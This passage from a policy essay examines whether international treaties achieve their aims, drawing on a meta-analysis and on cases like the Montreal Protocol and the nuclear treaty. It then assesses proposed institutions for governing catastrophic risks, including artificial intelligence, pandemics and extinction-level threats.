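| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | No nuclear weapons, except for five states | International inspectors and their agency's board | On the board, yes; permanent members of the Security Council keep a veto there | Sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoes them | Three months' notice; risk of sanctions or attack |
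| Chemical Weapons Convention | Destroy all stocks; no reservations to the main articles | International inspectors | Yes, even a nuclear power | Loss of voting rights; more needs the Security Council | Ninety days' notice; trade in some chemicals |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No biological weapons | Nobody independent | No | A complaint to the Security Council, open to veto | Three months' notice; costs little |
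| Montreal Protocol | Phase out listed chemicals; no reservations | A committee of members, then all of them | Yes on faster cuts, though they have always agreed | Help first, then warnings or loss of rights | A year's notice; trade in the chemicals |
| International Health Regulations | Report dangerous outbreaks; reservations allowed | The head of the World Health Organization, on emergencies only | Yes, but a state that objects in time is exempt | No penalty | Opt out by a deadline; costs little |

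In most of these arrangements, someone other than the accused state judges its conduct, but few of those judges have a penalty to impose.

The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have the shortest notice periods, at about three months, although a state that leaves one could do far more harm than a state that leaves a trade agreement. Governments wanted a way out in case their survival was at stake, and some would probably not have joined without one.

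### A review of 224 studies

A dozen prominent arrangements are a tiny sample of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence. In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Canada, published the first attempt to combine all the quantitative research on whether treaties achieve their aims. The team found 224 studies among 24,096 records from eleven databases, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only 82 were good enough and detailed enough for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. The work covered 53 treaties in six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance.

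Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable effect on average in the other five fields, and some treaties seemed to do harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman point to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. They suggest, much as Hathaway did, that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit. GATT, the WTO's predecessor, was associated with less child labour.

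The team also compared treaties outside trade and finance by whether they had mechanisms for complaints, oversight, transparency or enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Mathieu Poirier, a co-author, explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that enforcement meant a specific consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose. Financial sanctions and expulsion are examples. Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism.

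Treaties negotiated in smaller groups tended to do better, possibly because a large group working by consensus has to weaken the text until everyone accepts it. The measured effect also depended on the starting date. Studies that measured change from signing found the largest effects, those that started from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that started from entry into force found none. Hoffman's explanation is that the negotiations themselves change what governments and the public consider normal, and that this matters more than the legal process that follows. A simpler possibility is that governments adjust their laws before the treaty takes effect, which leaves little change to measure after that date.

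Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, outside trade and finance, new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the considerable effort they take. That standard would have ruled out much of what governments have agreed since 1945, including the health regulations.

### How much the review can prove

States choose which treaties to join, and this can make a treaty appear to have effects it doesn't have. As a placebo test, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, added membership of GATT or the WTO to 94 analyses from sixteen published studies of outcomes with little connection to trade, such as torture, literacy and whether a country had a legislature. At the threshold they used, chance alone should have made membership significant in about 10% of the analyses, but it was significant in about 34%. Membership seemed to raise life expectancy by about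 2%, for example.

Trade might really affect health or politics, so Chaudoin and colleagues repeated the test with a treaty on trade in endangered species. That treaty seemed to cut infant mortality by 8.1%. The most common statistical corrections did not solve the problem, and some created false results where there had been none. The fall in child labour that the review associates with GATT could easily be a false result too.

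The bias usually makes treaties look more effective than they are, so it casts more doubt on the successes in trade than on the failures elsewhere. Human rights is an exception, because there the bias can work in either direction. The finding on trade does have other support. Campos and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured positive results about the WTO, perhaps because the debate began with a study that found almost no effect. Tariff cuts are also an obvious way for a treaty to increase trade.

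The review compared outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows by converting them all to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is usually an estimate divided by its standard error, so it shows how clearly an effect stands out from noise but not how much the effect matters. Other things being equal, quadrupling the number of observations also doubles the Z-statistic. A trade study of 175 countries can use up to 15,225 pairs of countries a year, whereas a human rights study of the same countries has 175 observations a year. The pairs are not independent, but the method may still favour trade.

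A lack of significant results is weak evidence that treaties fail, because most studies of politics are too small to detect ordinary effects. Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, collected more than 16,000 tests from about 2,000 articles. The median analysis had about a 10% chance of detecting an effect of the size the literature suggests. Pooling studies makes effects easier to detect, but 82 studies are not many for 53 treaties. Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties in the five disappointing fields may simply lack rigorous research.

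Chilton and Posner (2018) argue in *Treaties and Human Rights* that long-term trends may explain the improvements that newer, favourable studies found after states ratified human rights treaties.

Some of the greatest successes are very hard to study this way. Every UN member belongs to the Montreal Protocol, so researchers can't compare its members with current non-members. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty has prevented a nuclear war, no dataset records it. The review also began with a different focus. Its registered plan has a narrower title, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, and doesn't list security among its example fields.

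The result on enforcement needs care because the plan counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, while the published definition requires a specific consequence from a legal authority. More importantly, governments choose mechanisms to suit the problem. Hoffman, Caleo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, observed that human rights treaties rely on reporting and complaints because they lack the reciprocity of trade. Comparing mechanisms therefore partly means comparing problems, and complaint procedures may look useless because states use them where progress is hardest. States may also accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply.

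The review gives good reason to doubt that a treaty will work merely because many governments have signed it. It does not show that adding a penalty would make a weak treaty effective, or that governments would sign a treaty that included one.

### Six explanations for success

Reciprocity best explains why trade treaties do well. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) describes a trade agreement as a set of bargains between pairs of countries. The WTO's 166 members form 13,695 pairs, and either country in a pair can respond to the other's breach without punishing anyone else. This would explain why trade treaties in the review did not need a formal enforcement mechanism, and why GATT survived for decades although a losing state could block any ruling. Reciprocity also helped prisoners of war on the western front. It does not work for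 a benefit that everyone shares, such as an intact ozone layer.

New democracies wanted a European human rights court to lock in their commitments by binding future governments. Lock-in is less useful for controlling weapons, because governments that feel secure in office rarely want to bind their successors.

Detecting breaches seems necessary but not sufficient. Nobody can penalize a breach they don't know about, but an inspector's report matters only if someone is willing to act on it. Air samples exposed the illegal CFC-11 in eastern China, and China then closed the factories. Inspectors detected North Korea's breach within months, but it still built a bomb. This may be why oversight and transparency made no difference on their own in Hoffman's review.

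Penalizing outsiders has worked well where members controlled something the outsiders needed. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban is the best example. To reduce oil pollution, coastal states similarly refused entry to tankers that did not meet a common standard. No treaty makes the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, binding, but countries raise their standards because blacklisting would cut their banks off from foreign ones.

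The threat is weaker against a state that can retaliate. Suppose five countries consider an agreement, and staying out saves each of them 3. If the other four join and put tariffs on the outsider, it loses 1 in trade with each, or 4 in all, so it does better to join. But if it can recover half that loss by imposing its own tariffs, it loses only 2 and still saves 3, so it stays out. Barrett and Dannenberg show that allowing retaliation makes this kind of failure more likely, and they doubt that an outsider's promise not to retaliate would be credible. American sanctions on the International Criminal Court are an extreme case, in which the outsider penalizes the members.

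They also tested the idea in laboratory games. In one version, a single player could commit the whole group to linking trade with a public good. In the other, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it that joining became worthwhile for the rest. Groups attempted the link less often under the second rule but were more likely to succeed, and on balance they did better. Because the players risked small sums rather than an export industry, the result is better evidence for the value of a minimum number of members than for how a great power would behave.

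A narrow task makes governments more willing to accept majority votes, as they have for ozone and chemical weapons. The EU is a large exception, but it had decades to build trust. A narrow task does not guarantee strong supervision. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention covers only one kind of weapon but has no inspectors.

The last possible explanation is the consent of the strongest states. They accepted strict limits on chemical weapons and CFCs, where they saw little to lose, but exempted themselves from the nuclear ban. The United States was also able to disable the WTO's appeals body. Other states can agree on rules without a great power, and most parties to the landmine ban have kept it, but they cannot expect those rules to restrain a power that stays out.

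There are too few cases to measure how much each condition contributed. The Montreal Protocol had nearly all the conditions, along with money for poorer members and an industry that could sell the substitutes. Copying one feature, such as its voting rule, might achieve very little.

### What changes when the harm is catastrophic

Most of these arrangements respond after something has gone wrong. That can work when the harm is reparable: Brazil's cotton growers eventually received payments from the United States, and the ozone layer is recovering. If a pathogen killed a tenth of humanity, the harm could not be repaired in any comparable way. A government that caused a global catastrophe would suffer from it too, which is a reason for caution, but it could still cause one by accident or by underestimating the danger.

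Institutions also learn from their failures. The International Atomic Energy Agency widened its inspections after discovering that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme, and WTO panels have worked out what vague rules mean over hundreds of disputes. A court for catastrophes might never hear a second case, so it would have little experience to learn from. Similarly, *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) relies on theory and laboratory experiments because serious pandemics are too rare for statistical conclusions. Near misses can partly make up for the lack of cases. Inspectors found Iraq's programme before it had produced a bomb, and the agency still learned from it. An institution that made states report their accidents could learn in the same way.

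Simmons found that human rights treaties work partly because the people they protect organise to enforce them. The people who would gain most from preventing human extinction cannot sue, vote or boycott a country's exports, because they have not been born. This difference is limited, since people alive today would also die in a severe pandemic or a nuclear war. But even for them, prevention is a public good. *For the Good of the Globe*, a paper on catastrophic biological risks, explains that nobody can exclude a country from the benefit of reducing them, which weakens the economic case for any one state to pay.

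It also matters who holds the dangerous capability. If only a few states or companies hold it, fewer parties have to agree, which helped with CFCs. But those states may be powers that no treaty has restrained against their will. If the capability is spread among private laboratories and firms, a government may comply in good faith without knowing what is happening on its territory, as apparently happened in China with CFC-11. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that companies selling made-to-order genetic material could become safe havens for misuse wherever the law does not require them to screen orders.

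### Total effort and the weakest participant

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett distinguishes dangers that depend on what all states do together, dangers that depend on whichever state does least, and dangers that one state or a few can deal with. Asteroids belong in the last group, and deflecting one might need little more than a space agency with enough money.

Limiting climate change depends on countries' total cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, so one country's cuts can make up for another's failure, and a treaty with incomplete membership still does some good. Even so, Barrett's *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (2016) uses simple game theory to show that governments can fail to prevent a disaster that they all want to avoid and could avoid. This is in large part because they are uncertain where the danger begins. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Climate negotiations and approaching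 catastrophes* (2012) describes how this uncertainty gives countries an incentive to pledge less than even a weak common target requires, and then to do less than they pledged.

An invented example shows why. Ten countries can each cut emissions by 10 units at a cost of 10, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 50. If everyone knows that 100 units of cuts will prevent it and the other nine have acted, the tenth country can avoid a loss of 50 by spending 10. Now suppose the necessary amount is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150 units. The tenth country's cuts then reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 10 percentage points, which is worth 5 to it, so it doesn't make them. The other nine face the same calculation. Yet all ten would be better off if they all acted, because each country's cuts are worth 5 to every one of them, or 50 in total.

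Eradicating a disease is closer to a weakest-link problem, because a virus that survives in one country can return to the rest. Caparrós and Finus describe an experiment with this structure. Each player picks a number from 1 to 7, and the payoff depends on that number and on the lowest number in the group. If everyone picks 7, each player gets 130. A player who picks 1 gets 70 whatever the others pick, while one who picks 7 gets only 10 if someone else picks 1. The lowest number quickly fell to almost 1 as groups repeated the game, even though the best outcome for each player is also the best for the group.

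Small doubts are enough to cause this. Suppose a player is in a group of eight, and each of the other seven independently picks 7 with the same probability and otherwise picks 1. Picking 7 is better than the safe choice only if the chance that all seven others pick 7 is above one half. Each of them must therefore be more than about 90.6% likely to pick 7. In a group of twenty, that threshold rises to about 96.4%.

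Real countries also differ in what they can afford. Caparrós and Finus argue that reassurance is then not enough, and that richer countries have to help pay for poorer countries' efforts. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* makes the same point about the last country with a disease. If eliminating the disease would benefit the world as a whole but cost that country more than it gains, others have to offer an incentive or impose a penalty. Players in another experiment reached the best result when they could exclude unreliable members from the group. Countries tried this with border closures during COVID-19, but they cannot exclude anyone from the atmosphere or shut out a virus for long.

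### Twenty actors and one breach

The effect of numbers is easy to calculate for accidents. Suppose, purely hypothetically, that 20 actors can each cause a global catastrophe, that each has a 1% chance of a disastrous breach in any year, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one breach occurs in a year is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

Over ten years, the group's risk is about 87%. To bring the group's yearly risk down to 1%, each actor would have to cut its own from 1% to about 0.05%.

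The WTO's compliance rate of about 60% is useful because each act of compliance has value of its own, but the same rate would be far from enough for catastrophic risks. If 12 of the 20 actors eliminated their risk and eight did nothing, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would still be about 8%.

Even so, every reduction in risk helps, so this is not purely a weakest-link problem. While the individual risks are small, the total is roughly their sum. If 19 of 20 actors cut their risk from 1% to 0.1% and the last stays at 1%, the total falls from 18% to about 3%. The last actor matters most when it is much more dangerous than the others. If its risk were 10%, the total would be about 12% even after the others' cuts, and most of it would come from that one actor. A partial agreement is therefore worth having unless it pushes the dangerous work to actors outside it.

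The 18% figure also assumes that the actors' failures are independent. If all 20 used the same faulty safety system, their failures would tend to occur together. The chance of at least one failure in a given year would be lower than 18%, and correcting one fault could protect everyone. An arms race could also change the individual risks, because each actor would hurry to keep up with the others.

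### Which features carry over

Penalties for states that stay out carry over to catastrophic risks better than most features of these arrangements, because members can impose them before anything goes wrong. For the penalties to work, members must control the supply of something outsiders want, such as specialised equipment, and enough states must join at the start to make staying out unattractive. The penalties may fail completely against a great power with its own supply.

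Helping poorer members is more valuable when the risk is catastrophic. The Montreal Protocol's fund helped poorer countries cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals faster, and any cut was useful. But if one poorly protected laboratory could endanger everyone, wealthy countries would have a selfish reason to pay for its safety.

A narrow task and quick votes on technical limits should also work for catastrophic risks, provided the danger is understood well enough to list. The ozone treaty's quick votes do not cover new chemicals, and with a fast-moving technology, new dangers may matter most.

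Verification would work for catastrophic risks only where there is a physical bottleneck to monitor, as there is with plutonium but not with germs. Inspectors would also have to detect a breach while it was still being prepared, which means searching the places that states and companies most want to keep private.

Retaliation in kind is nearly useless once the harm is irreversible, and releasing a second pathogen in response to the first would only add to the harm. Compensation, gradual compliance and rules that judges refine over many cases work only if the first mistakes are survivable. A government that wants to restrain its successors could still lock in commitments, but the most worrying governments would be those that do not want to.

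The right to withdraw is the hardest feature to replace. It does limited damage when the departing state mostly hurts itself, as Britain did by leaving the EU, but North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while working towards a nuclear bomb. With a technology that could cause a global catastrophe, a state might finish what it had begun within the three months' notice that treaty requires, before anyone else could prepare.

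## Proposals for institutions to govern catastrophic risks

Most proposals for governing catastrophic risks borrow from an existing arrangement, such as a human rights declaration, a criminal court or a weapons inspectorate. This makes them easier to judge, since the existing arrangement has a track record. Few explain what would persuade a reluctant great power to join.

### A declaration and a new crime

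*What if states don't listen?* proposes a "Universal Declaration against Extinction" that would make governments responsible for reckless technological development within their borders. The proposal is modelled on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was not binding, and the treaties that gave that declaration legal force came decades later.

Weaker versions of this declaration already exist. In 1997 the members of UNESCO declared that present generations should try to ensure the survival of humankind, and in September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. Neither text gives anyone the power to judge a government's conduct. But human rights treaties have worked best where citizens could use them at home, and people have begun to use them against at least one global danger. In April 2024 an association of older Swiss women persuaded the European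 Court of Human Rights that Switzerland had violated the Convention by doing too little about climate change. Someone worried about a secret laboratory would have much less evidence to show a judge than these women, who had lived through heatwaves.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), suggests exploring whether to make the deliberate or reckless imposition of extinction risk an international crime. Prosecutors could then act before a catastrophe occurred. The offence would be hard to define, because someone would have to decide what probability of extinction makes an act criminal, and whether a government commits the crime by keeping a large nuclear arsenal. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether even using nuclear weapons would be illegal for a state whose survival was at stake.

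The campaign to outlaw "ecocide" suggests how such a crime might fare. In 2021 a panel of lawyers defined ecocide as unlawful or wanton acts that the perpetrator knows will probably cause severe and either widespread or long-term environmental damage. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding it to the Rome Statute in 2024. Members of the International Criminal Court could add a crime by a two-thirds vote, without the seven-eighths ratification they need to change the court's jurisdiction. But the court could not prosecute the new crime if it was committed by a national of a member that had rejected it, or on that member's territory. When members added new weapons offences, they agreed to give non-members the same protection. If they did so again for a crime of imposing extinction risk, the court could not prosecute American, Chinese or Russian officials for it.

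Security Council Resolution 1540 already requires every state to outlaw private attempts to obtain weapons of mass destruction. A similar duty to punish reckless experiments might reach private individuals, and it would rely on national police and courts. Governments would have less reason to resist this than a rule that exposed their own officials to prosecution.

### The responsibility to protect after Libya

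The responsibility to protect is the principle that a state's sovereignty depends on protecting its people from mass atrocities, and that other states may step in if it fails. An international commission sponsored by Canada proposed it in 2001, after the genocide in Rwanda and the wars in the Balkans. Luban (2018) recalls in *R2H and the Prospects For Peace* that the commission also had in mind "other forms of man-made catastrophe". UN members narrowed the idea in 2005 to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They agreed that other countries should first use peaceful means, and that only the Security Council could authorise force.

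The forum essay argues that the principle should apply even more strongly to a danger that threatens everyone. But governments have already resisted a much smaller extension. In 2008 Myanmar's military rulers refused foreign aid after a devastating cyclone, and France asked the Security Council to compel them to accept it. Luban writes that China, Russia and South Africa led the opposition, and the Council did nothing. Like refusing aid, running a dangerous laboratory or refusing to fight an epidemic is not one of the four crimes the principle covers.

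The Libyan war of 2011 made an extension less likely. In March, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Ten members voted in favour and five abstained, including Russia and China. NATO's air campaign continued until rebels had overthrown Gaddafi, whom they killed in October. Libya later fell into another civil war. Russia and China complained that they had not agreed to a change of government. That October they vetoed a resolution condemning Syria's repression of protesters, and the Russian ambassador cited Libya as a reason. Syria was a Russian ally, so Russia might have used its veto anyway.

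The Council has since invoked the principle elsewhere, including over Mali and the Central African Republic, but it has not authorised another war against a functioning government. In November 2011, Brazil tried to repair the damage by proposing that the Council monitor how states carry out such a mandate. This was a sensible answer to the Russian complaint, but it had little effect.

Libya had also given up a nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. North Korea's government said in 2011 that the deal had been a trick to disarm the country before attacking it. That explanation leaves out Gaddafi's threats to his own people. Still, a ruler asked by outsiders to give up a dangerous technology would probably remember that Gaddafi was overthrown and killed.

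### Investigating outbreaks of unknown origin

The essay also proposes a UN unit, modeled on arms control, that could send teams anywhere to examine worrying technology. The secretary-general could then recommend sanctions to the Security Council.

The secretary-general already has the power to investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons if a member state asks. Rhodes and Kemp note that the global bodies for human and animal health have agreed to give technical support. Less than four weeks after an attack near Damascus in 2013, investigators confirmed that sarin had been used. But they had no mandate to say who was responsible, and they needed the Syrian government's permission to enter the country.

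An inspection unit for new technology would also need rules to check compliance against. If no treaty forbids an experiment, inspectors could report that it looked dangerous, but not that anyone had broken an obligation.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, proposed a narrower body, the Joint Assessment Mechanism, to investigate serious outbreaks of unknown origin. The World Health Organization (WHO) studies natural outbreaks and the UN secretary-general can investigate suspected attacks, but no international body is clearly in charge when an outbreak might be natural, accidental or deliberate. A standing team could start work without any government having to accuse another.

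COVID-19 shows both the need for such a team and the limits of what it could do. WHO's international experts did not begin work in Wuhan until January 2021, more than a year after the first known cases. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that the available evidence favoured a natural spillover from animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the information it requested, including genetic sequences from early patients and details of laboratory safety. The proposed team could not have forced China to hand these over. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members the right to demand an inspection, but none has ever used it.

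As supporters can argue, a state would probably look worse refusing a standing, neutral team than refusing an accuser, but refusal is poor evidence of guilt. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the late 1990s, even though it turned out to have destroyed its stocks years earlier. The mechanism might help most by working quickly, since samples from travellers and foreign hospitals could reveal a lot before anyone got into the country.

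### Treaties that tighten when warnings appear

Rhodes and Kemp mapped the institutions that deal with eight global hazards and found that no central body has the power to foresee catastrophes or coordinate the response. Governments' efforts also don't match the dangers. Super-volcanic eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, and asteroid impacts on a comparable scale only once in several hundred thousand. Yet asteroids have a warning network and a planning group linked to the UN, while volcanoes are mostly left to informal networks of scientists. The Biological Weapons Convention had three support staff, compared with around 500 at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The mapping dates from 2019, so its account of AI and pandemics is out of date.

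Rhodes and Kemp also found that climate agreements are designed for average warming and have no procedure for responding rapidly to a tipping point, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. They recommend research on "tail risk treaties", which would address unlikely but extreme outcomes by making obligations stricter when agreed warning signs appeared.

This could make strict duties easier to accept. Suppose emergency cuts in emissions would cost a country 50, and the warning has a 10% chance of appearing. The expected cost at signing is only 5, so a government that would never spend 50 today might agree. But if the warning appears, the country must pay the full 50 and has a new reason to leave. The treaty would therefore need a long notice period or a penalty for leaving, such as the loss of trade that states outside the Montreal Protocol face.

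The Montreal Protocol is the closest large precedent, because its members tightened their limits as the evidence grew. But they made a new decision each time, while a tail risk treaty would settle the response in advance.

The asteroid network does have an automatic trigger. It issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. In January 2025 it did so for the asteroid 2024 YR4. The estimated chance rose to about 3% in February, then fell almost to zero as astronomers took more measurements. The procedure worked well, but it only informed governments. If a 1% estimate had obliged them to close factories, they would surely have disputed it. Some dangers may also give no usable warning, such as an engineered pathogen that might go unnoticed until people fell ill.

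### The emergency platform and the 2024 pact

In 2021 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an "emergency platform" to bring together governments, UN agencies, companies and others during a complex global crisis. It resembled the WHO's system for declaring health emergencies, but would have covered any kind of shock. Some governments worried about giving one official the power to decide when a crisis had begun.

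When UN members adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024, they asked the secretary-general to consider ways to strengthen the response to "complex global shocks", within existing authorities and in consultation with member states, but they did not create the platform. Russia wanted stronger protection for sovereignty and proposed an amendment stating that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved not to consider the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions.

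Guterres's supporters could fairly argue that quick coordination is useful even without new legal powers. But most governments were slow to act in early 2020 even after the WHO declared an emergency.

### What AI researchers take from the precedents

Researchers on artificial intelligence have studied these precedents in particular detail. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) asked whether one global institution should oversee AI or several should share the work. A single institution would have more influence over states, avoid contradictory rules and make it cheaper for poor countries and campaign groups to take part. Members of the Montreal Protocol, for example, long encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, even though these gases warm the climate.

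A central institution would also be slow to create and hard to correct. The first round of world tariff talks took eight months in 1947, while the round that began in 1986 took 91. Powerful states might stay out if the rules were strict, but weak rules might achieve nothing. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than a patchwork of separate institutions, and recommended monitoring the patchwork before replacing it.

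The paper uses the World Trade Organization (WTO) as an example of a powerful central institution. But the WTO's Appellate Body had stopped working two months before the paper appeared, so the WTO is now a better example of how such an institution can fail. The paper also reports that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. This matters for other catastrophic risks as well as AI, because restricting trade with states outside a treaty is one of the few penalties that might help prevent a catastrophe.

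Patchworks also have a drawback, because governments can choose the forum that suits them. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then into the trade system, over the objections of developing countries. The campaign against landmines used the same tactic when it left a deadlocked forum. Whether changing forums on AI is more likely to override objections or get past a deadlock depends on who makes the change. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States led most successful examples.

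Wasil and colleagues compared five security agreements. They recommend strong verification, technical staff who can keep up with the field, extra seats for leading AI powers and shared benefits for countries that join. One of the five, the Wassenaar Arrangement, coordinates export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its decisions require consensus, and Russia has blocked updates to the control lists since invading Ukraine. The other members cannot expel Russia, so they have imposed controls outside the arrangement. An agreement on AI chips could have the same problem if every member had a veto.

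The nuclear precedent is the most popular, and many authors have proposed an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hatz's review found that most analyses also stress the limits of this precedent. Software is easy to copy and changes fast, private companies do most of the research, and governments lack the agreement about the danger that they had after Hiroshima. Several authors therefore propose monitoring the advanced chips that developers need, much as inspectors monitor uranium. Chips are tangible and few companies make them, but they are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Once someone leaks a trained model, controlling chips does little to stop others from using it.

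Some works in the review borrow from nuclear strategy instead. One proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers threaten to sabotage each other's AI systems to deter each other from seeking dominance. This requires no treaty, but it would leave the powers uncertain about each other's intentions in a field where progress is hard to observe.

Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it can show what will not work or make ambitious ideas respectable. This is a fair reason to study nuclear history, but it does not help much in deciding which of the proposed institutions governments should build.

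### What exists for AI in late 2026

International commitments on AI are mostly voluntary. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) shows that governments still make the final decisions even where companies and campaigners take part in the talks. Participation is also uneven. A UN report cited in *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) found that all seven G7 members had joined every prominent governance effort it examined, while more than a hundred countries had joined none.

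The main binding treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The first signatories included the European Union, Britain and the United States. Parties must ensure that public bodies use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they can choose how to apply these principles to companies. The treaty does not cover defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. They report to a conference of the parties, and the treaty creates no court.

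The EU's AI Act is much stricter, because it is ordinary EU law. Ministers adopted it by qualified majority, and it applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Like the ozone treaty, the act makes access to a large market depend on following the rules. It does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes.

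In the 2024 Pact for the Future, UN members agreed to create two bodies on AI, which they set up in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts that summarises the evidence on AI, and the other is an annual dialogue where governments discuss AI. Neither can make rules, and the panel's work excludes military AI. Separate talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced a treaty.

The United States and China, which lead in AI, have so far made only political commitments to each other. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay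 under human control (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Voice of America reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, though no written statement mentioned this agreement.

A channel for incidents is a modest start that could let the two powers learn from near misses, but it creates no obligation that an inspector could check. Even a treaty between them might not be enough, because companies hold much of the capability. Chesterman notes that companies released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford researchers counted for 2022.

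### How much authority to pool

The best-known argument for far stronger institutions is philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons happen to need materials that are hard to make. If anyone could have built one from sand and a microwave oven, cities might not have survived.

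Bostrom argues that such a discovery would probably be fatal unless states could do two things they cannot do now: police people so closely that almost nobody could use the technology, and settle the most serious problems of cooperation between states, even if some object. In one deliberately extreme illustration, everyone wears a device that records their surroundings, and officials watch for signs of danger. This would require delegation and pooling far beyond anything in the European Union.

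Such a system might itself become a permanent tyranny, which many definitions count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges this risk and notes that building the system would create it, even if nobody meant to switch it on. His argument is conditional and does not show that a black ball exists. Its strongest defence is that institutions take decades to build, so waiting for proof could leave too little time to build them. That supports preparing narrower controls, such as limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers, more clearly than it supports surveillance of everyone.

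By contrast, Lerner (2018), a law professor, argues in *The Tower of Babel Revisited* that a global authority with modern technology and a mission to save humanity could be more dangerous than the threats it was meant to prevent. Voters can remove a national government, but it is unclear who could remove the officials of a global one. A single institution is also prone to groupthink. Most Western experts failed to foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union, and a global body might similarly misjudge risks and commit everyone to tackling the wrong danger or adopting the wrong remedy.

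Lerner illustrates the value of independent efforts with some arithmetic. If ten separate teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or about 65%.

This is a good argument for letting many laboratories look for a vaccine, because everyone benefits if one of them succeeds. But if ten countries each run an experiment with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is also 65%. Decentralisation is therefore dangerous when a single failure is enough to harm everyone.

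Most of the institutions in the historical record are too weak to restrain a large state, and none commands its own army. Lerner's warning about tyranny applies much better to Bostrom's surveillance system than to an inspectorate with one task. Lerner's point about accountability does apply to bodies with limited powers, because members of the WTO and the European Convention on Human Rights have found it hard to correct their judges.

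A third position would redefine sovereignty. Eyal Benvenisti, an international lawyer, argued in 2013 that sovereigns are trustees of humanity and must consider the interests of foreigners as well as those of their own citizens. Benvenisti wrote that a state used to resemble the owner of a large, isolated estate but is now more like the owner of a flat in a crowded building. Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent developed a similar theory in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), with more emphasis on international organisations. Luban builds on both to argue that every state has a responsibility to help control cross-border threats to peace. A state that failed to do so would normally face a legal and political response, which avoids the association with military force that damaged the responsibility to protect.

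Critics point out that colonial powers also called themselves trustees. Luban replies that under this theory every state is both trustee and beneficiary, so none has a special right to govern another. Another objection is that voters may not want to help foreigners. Luban answers that international law already forbids some things a majority might choose, such as a war of aggression.

Benvenisti's theory covers only cases where a state can help foreigners without harming its own people. Giving early warning of an outbreak may not qualify, since other countries banned South Africa's travellers after it did so. Luban would go further, arguing that cooperation serves every country's long-term interest and that a government's duties extend to its citizens' grandchildren. But each country would still prefer the others to bear the burden, and Luban concedes that overcoming this will take "great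 ingenuity in institutional design". Benvenisti's theory also leaves open who would judge or enforce states' obligations. It would probably influence states gradually, for example through treaties that give foreigners access to a country's environmental information.

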